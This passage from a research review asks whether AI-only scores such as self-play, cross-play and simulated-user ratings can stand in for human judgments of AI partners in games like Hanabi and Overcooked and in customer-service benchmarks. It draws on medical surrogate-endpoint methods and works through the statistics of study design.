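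Clones also fail to capture how people adapt during a game. The clone built by Carroll and colleagues takes only the current state of the game as input, so it responds to a partner that has been in its way for a minute as it would to one that has just arrived. People playing in Cramped Room learned to step aside after noticing that self-play-trained agents always carried soup along the same route, even when someone was standing there. The researchers suspect that this is why these agents did less badly with people than with the clone.

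The simulated humans in the Hanabi challenge remember the current game, so Dizdarević and colleagues argue that they can adapt to a partner with different conventions. But they do not learn from one game to the next, as the experts in the piKL3 study probably did. They were also trained on games between people who shared conventions, which gave them few examples of what a player does after a partner ignores several hints. In the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, some people responded by giving up on Other-Play. A simulated human may keep giving sensible hints to such a partner and so score higher with it than a discouraged person would. Scores with simulated humans can therefore be too low for a strange partner that people would learn to handle, and too high for one they would stop trusting.

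### Simulated users of AI assistants

Language models can play the part of a person and then fill in a questionnaire, so they could in principle supply the opinions about an AI partner that self-play and cross-play scores leave out. Developers already use them this way to test AI assistants, and two studies from 2026 compared them with real users. Both studies used τ-bench, where an AI agent handles customer-service requests from a language model playing the customer.

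Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared these people with 31 language models in the same role. They combined six measures into an index of similarity from 0 to 100. Four measures compare how customers write, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it. The best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

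The simulated customers gave all their details at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The agent therefore succeeded more often with them than with people. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent too generously afterwards, overestimating people's ratings of how human it seemed by 55% of the scale and their overall ratings by 18%.

A model that judges like a person does not necessarily behave like one. Of the 16 models in the paper's main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's, but its writing style was the least like theirs. Four models specially trained to imitate users or behave like humans scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, below most of the general-purpose models. Newer models may do better, although Zhou and colleagues found that, outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more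 realistic.

That study tested only one agent, so it cannot show whether simulated users would rank several agents in the wrong order. The ranking would still be correct if they were equally generous to every agent. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks, gives reason to doubt that the errors are uniform. The simulations underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so they could favour an agent that does best on moderately difficult tasks. The choice of language model to play the customer also changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

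## What a human test of the proxy would need

No experiment has yet included enough agents to show whether any AI-only score can serve as a proxy for how people will receive an AI partner. Such a study is feasible, but its design depends on how researchers want to use the score.

### Screening, ranking and training

The least demanding use of the proxy is screening, in which a researcher discards every agent that scores below some cut-off and tests the rest with people, much as Strouse and colleagues did. The score doesn't have to rank the good agents correctly, but agents that people would have liked must score above the cut-off. A study of screening therefore has to include poor agents and count how many well-liked ones the cut-off rejects. If it rejects none of ten well-liked agents, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 26%, and if it rejects none of 30, as high as 10%. In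 the experiment by Kang and colleagues, a cross-play cut-off would have rejected E3T and MEP first, although both seemed to do well with people.

Ranking good agents is harder, and a study of it should leave out random and broken agents, which make almost any score look accurate. If scores and average ratings both follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of *r* between them means that the score puts this share of pairs in the right order:

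$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If the correlation is 0.5, a researcher who picks the higher-scoring of two agents would pick the more popular one 67% of the time. If it is 0.8, they would do so 80% of the time.

The most demanding use of the score is as a training target, because training will raise the score by any available means, including ones that don't help people, such as the private conventions of self-play. A correlation across existing agents is a reason to try the score as a reward, but researchers would then have to train new agents, giving the score more and more weight, and check that people's ratings keep rising.

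### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when the outcome they care about, such as survival, takes years to measure. They often measure a substitute, called a surrogate endpoint. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies* (Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-known failure of this approach. The US Food and Drug Administration approved three drugs because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with an almost fourfold increase in deaths from heart complications. A trial after approval found that patients taking the drugs died at twice the rate of those on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that predicted death.

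Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. A measure is a surrogate only if testing whether treatments differ on it is also a valid test of whether they differ on the true endpoint. This essentially requires the surrogate to capture the whole effect of the treatment. In simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}[T\mid S,Z]=\mathbb{E}[T\mid S]$$

where *T* is the true endpoint, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment. Once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment does not improve the prediction.

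For AI partners, *Z* is the agent, *S* its AI-only score and *T* a person's rating, so the test requires two agents with the same score to get the same average rating. The results so far make this very unlikely. In the 2025 Hanabi study, for example, Other-Play and level 4 of off-belief learning had nearly equal self-play scores, but people rated Other-Play much lower. Few medical surrogates would pass either. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and Molenberghs and colleagues report that several researchers consider the criteria too strict for real trials. Small studies are also more likely to confirm a surrogate wrongly, because they may miss a treatment effect that the surrogate doesn't capture.

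Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure readings might predict heart disease well enough to compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a cross-play score that works for agents trained without human data might fail for agents that imitate people. A study therefore has to include the kinds of agents researchers plan to use the score for.

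Later work replaced the yes-or-no definition with measures of strength. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) proposed two. One is the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint among patients on the same treatment. The other is the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on the true endpoint divided by its effect on the surrogate. Suppose one agent leads another by 2 points in self-play and by 3 points in average rating. The relative effect is 1.5, but that comparison doesn't show that the ratio would be the same for another pair of agents.

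Checking this requires many trials. If *a* is a treatment's effect on the surrogate in one trial and *b* its effect on the true endpoint, the simplest measure of how well *a* predicts *b* across trials is

$$R^2_{\text{trial}}=\frac{\text{Cov}(a,b)^2}{\text{Var}(a)\,\text{Var}(b)}$$

This is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two effects. The measure for individual patients has the same form but uses differences between patients within a trial.

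| In medicine | With AI partners |
|---|---|
| **Patient** | Participant |
| **Treatment compared with a control** | Agent compared with a common reference agent |
| **Effect on the surrogate** | Difference in AI-only score |
| **Effect on the true endpoint** | Difference in average rating |
| **Association among patients in a trial** | Whether people who score higher with an agent also rate it more highly |
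| **Association across trials** | Whether agents with higher scores get higher average ratings |

An association among individuals is not enough in either field. Skilled players may score well with an agent and enjoy the game, but that does not show that they would enjoy it more with a higher-scoring agent. Self-play and cross-play scores do not vary from one participant to the next, so they can be associated with people's responses only across agents.

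Molenberghs and colleagues warn that a regression on only five trials can give overly optimistic or unreliable results. They analysed five trials of a schizophrenia drug, with a 30-item symptom scale as the surrogate and the clinician's overall impression as the true endpoint. The surrogate consistently looked better when they used the five trials as the units of analysis than when they used the 176 investigators who had treated the patients. The investigators were not an ideal unit either, because some had treated only two patients.

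*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to simulated users of AI assistants. It compares simulators' rankings of nine agents with a ranking based on real users' satisfaction. It measures agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of agent pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. The simulator SimulatorArena scored 0.67, and one built on the language model Sonnet 5 scored 0.44. If there were no ties, they ordered 30 and 26 of the 36 pairs correctly. Yet the Sonnet 5 simulator behaved more like real users on both of the study's other measures (87 to 79 and 83 to 74 out of 100). The four-pair difference is small, but it illustrates why researchers should test the ranking directly, even if a proxy closely resembles people.

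### The number of agents

The Fisher transformation shows how uncertain a correlation is. It converts a correlation *r* into

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

If the agents are a random sample, the error in *z* roughly follows a bell curve, with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* agents. If a study finds a correlation of 0.5, *z* is 0.549. With seven agents, as in the 2025 study without RandomBot, the standard error is 1/√4, or 0.5. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.5, or −0.431 to 1.529. This corresponds to correlations from −0.41 to 0.91, so the proxy score could be anything from misleading to excellent. With 30 agents, the correlation interval runs from 0.17 to 0.73.

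The same formula gives the number of agents needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation at the usual 5% level:

$$n=3+\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z}\right)^2$$

| True correlation | Pairs of agents in the right order | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 60% | 85 |
| **0.5** | 67% | 29 |
| **0.7** | 75% | 14 |
| **0.9** | 86% | 7 |

With seven agents, a study would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in five. Even a detected correlation is only probably not zero, which is weak evidence that the proxy can rank agents. If the true correlation were 0.8, a study with 29 agents would have an 80% chance of showing that it is higher than 0.5.

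These numbers apply when researchers know each agent's average rating exactly. In practice, each average comes from a limited number of people who disagree, which adds noise and weakens the observed correlation. The next table assumes that the true correlation is 0.5 and that differences between agents account for 11% of the variance in individual ratings, about the minimum implied by the coordination result in the 2025 study. Each design collects 900 ratings.

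| Agents | Ratings per agent | Chance of detecting the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| **15** | 60 | 42% |
| **30** | 30 | 70% |
| **45** | 20 | 83% |

The 2025 study had about 60 ratings per agent. To test the proxy, it would have been better to spread the participants over more agents. But extra agents help only if they differ substantially, and 45 training runs of one algorithm would mostly show how that algorithm varies between runs.

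New experiments still tend to test very few agents. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 62 students each herded virtual cows with an agent that followed one of three policies. For each of the two learned policies, the researchers used the two agents that finished the task fastest. That is sensible for comparing policies at their best, but it removes the differences in score needed to test a proxy.

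### The planned Lunar Lander study

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* describes a planned test that would check more directly whether cross-play predicts results with people. One hundred participants, recruited through a university, will fly a lunar lander with agents trained by four methods. Each participant will play 20 games alone, then 20 with each of four agents in random order, then 20 more alone. A game lasts about ten seconds, so each participant will play for about 20 minutes.

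Simmons and colleagues will use ten separately trained agents per method, 40 in all. Each participant gets a random number from 1 to 10 and plays with the agent of that number from every method, so ten people play with each agent. The researchers will analyse the average scores with this model:

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_j+u_i+v_{j,k_i}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

- ***y*ᵢⱼ** is participant *i*'s average score with method *j*.
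- **β₀** is the expected score of a typical participant with a typical agent trained with constrained partners, the researchers' own method.
- **βⱼ** is how much higher or lower the expected score is with method *j*.
- ***u*ᵢ** is how much better or worse participant *i* plays than a typical participant. In the pilot, people's average scores differed by several hundred points, which could otherwise hide the differences between methods.
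- ***v*** is how much the agent with participant *i*'s number, *k*ᵢ, differs from the average agent of its method. Without this term, one lucky training run could make a whole method look good.
- **ε** is the variation that remains.

The model also adjusts for playing order, since people may improve during the session. The researchers will claim success for their method only if it beats each of the other three.

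This design separates a method from its individual training runs better than most earlier studies, but four methods are very few for testing whether cross-play predicts human results. Averaged over all four kinds of AI partner, the cross-play rewards were 251.7 for training with a population of learning agents, 250.8 for constrained partners, 244.4 for Fictitious Co-Play and 227.7 for training with a single partner. The first three scores are too close to rank firmly, so cross-play clearly predicts only that people will do worst with the fourth method. A random ranking would put that method last a quarter of the time and match the full cross-play order one time in 24. With four methods, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

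A failed forecast could be more informative. If people clearly scored higher with the single-partner agents than with the rest, cross-play would have missed a large difference in at least one game. The 40 individual agents could also help show whether cross-play can identify the best of several training runs, a narrower question that matters to developers. Ten people per agent may be too few to measure such differences well, and the researchers expect only an imprecise estimate of the variation between runs.

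The study will provide less evidence about reception. Participants fill in a questionnaire only after the final solo games, 80 games after last playing with their first agent. They identify the agents by colour and rank them by how successful the partnership seemed, which is closer to judging the score than how much they liked the partner. They then rate only their highest- and lowest-ranked agents on how much each agent helped the score and supported the participant's style of play. Simmons and colleagues had not published any results by early December 2026.

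### Measuring reception

The two questionnaires from the experiment with Piers and Rainbow offer a more careful measure. Attig and colleagues developed the Perceived Cooperativity Scale to measure how capable and cooperative a partner seems in a single task. Its 14 statements include one that the agent made its goals clear. Their Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, with three statements each on the team, the participant's own contribution and the partner's.

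The researchers tested the scales on 409 people in three studies. Besides the 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people checked facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. The drivers answered only the cooperativity scale, because the researchers did not think a trip planner had enough agency to seem like a teammate.

Cronbach's alpha, a measure of a questionnaire's reliability, is close to 1 when people answer related statements consistently. It averaged 0.93 for the cooperativity scale, 0.91 for the team statements and 0.77 for the partner statements, but only 0.55 for the statements about people's own contribution. In Hanabi, people rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had, so a study of AI partners could leave those statements out.

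Attig and colleagues have not yet shown that the scales predict anything people do. On average, cooperativity ratings correlated at 0.74 with perceived competence and 0.57 with warmth. If the scale mostly measures how competent an agent seems, AI-only scores could look like better predictors of reception than they are. A new study should also include the six questions from the 2025 teamwork rating, so that researchers can compare the results. Attig and colleagues recommend giving the scales after each partner, because people who answer only at the end may blend their memories of different partners.

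Researchers could check the questionnaire answers against a choice with consequences. McKee and colleagues let people choose between playing again with an agent and playing alone, but that choice does not show how strongly someone prefers one agent to another. A study could offer a final round with either of two agents, plus a small bonus for taking the less preferred one. Someone who refuses an extra $1 but accepts $2 values playing with their preferred agent at $1 to $2 more than playing with the other. Participants would make this choice for several bonus amounts, and the researchers would carry out one of the choices, picked at random, so that people have a reason to answer honestly. Pay for the final round should not depend on points, or people might choose an agent they dislike because they expect to earn more with it.

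### Experience and time together

Experienced players and beginners can disagree about the same agent, so an average over whoever signs up may describe neither group. A study should recruit a set number of each, have both groups rate every agent, and report the correlations for each group separately. Siu and colleagues (2025) collected no data on age, culture or familiarity with AI, so they could not check whether those mattered.

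Most ratings also come after very little play, such as four games in the 2025 Hanabi study and just over three minutes in the Lunar Lander study. First impressions are a fair test of zero-shot scores, which also measure how partners play when they first meet. But people can learn a strange partner's habits or grow tired of a partner they liked at first, so an AI-only score might predict early ratings and not later ones. To check this, researchers could collect ratings after the first few games and again after ten or twenty, and invite some participants back for later sessions.

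### A plan fixed in advance

Before anyone plays, the researchers should publish the list of agents, the pool of AI partners for cross-play, the scoring rule and the one AI-only score that they will treat as the main test, so that they cannot choose any of these to suit the ratings. The agents should cover a wide range of scores, with a limit on how many come from any one family of methods. The model for the analysis could borrow from the Lunar Lander plan:

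$$R_{ia}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1x_a+p_i+w_a+e_{ia}$$

Here *R*ᵢₐ is participant *i*'s rating of agent *a*, *x*ₐ is the agent's AI-only score, and *p*ᵢ is how generous the participant is. The term *w*ₐ is how far the agent's typical rating lies above or below what its score predicts, and *e*ᵢₐ is the remaining variation. The score explains this share of the differences between agents:

$$\frac{\gamma_1^2\,\text{Var}(x)}{\gamma_1^2\,\text{Var}(x)+\text{Var}(w)}$$

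If the relationship is a straight line, Prentice's strict criterion means that *w*ₐ is zero for every agent. Replacing the rating with each agent's average human-AI score in the same analysis would test the score link. Keeping the rating and using that average as *x*ₐ would test the reception link.

The plan should also state in advance which results would count as failure. Suppose the researchers decide that a score is useful for ranking only if its correlation with average ratings is at least 0.5. With 45 agents, an observed correlation of 0.1 would have a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.38. With 20 ratings per agent, correcting for noise in the ratings would raise the upper limit to about 0.45, so the score would still fail. An observed correlation of 0.5 would be inconclusive, because the true value could easily be above or below the threshold.

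Paying the participants would not be the main obstacle. If each person rated two agents, 900 ratings would take 450 people. Paying them at the 2025 study's rates, up to $30 each, would cost at most $13,500. Testing beginners and experienced players in equal numbers, with 20 ratings per agent from each group, would double that to $27,000. Giving people more time to get to know the agents would cost more. The experts in the piKL3 study earned 60 cents a point, or about $260 for 20 games at their average scores, so paying 450 people on those terms would cost about $117,000. These figures exclude staff, recruitment and the bonuses for choosing a partner.

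Finding 45 agents that differ enough from each other may be harder. Siu and colleagues had only 13 kinds of Hanabi agents to choose from, and the published Overcooked comparisons cover only about a dozen main training methods. Researchers could add agents trained with different settings or stopped at different stages, but more developers would first have to release their trained agents.
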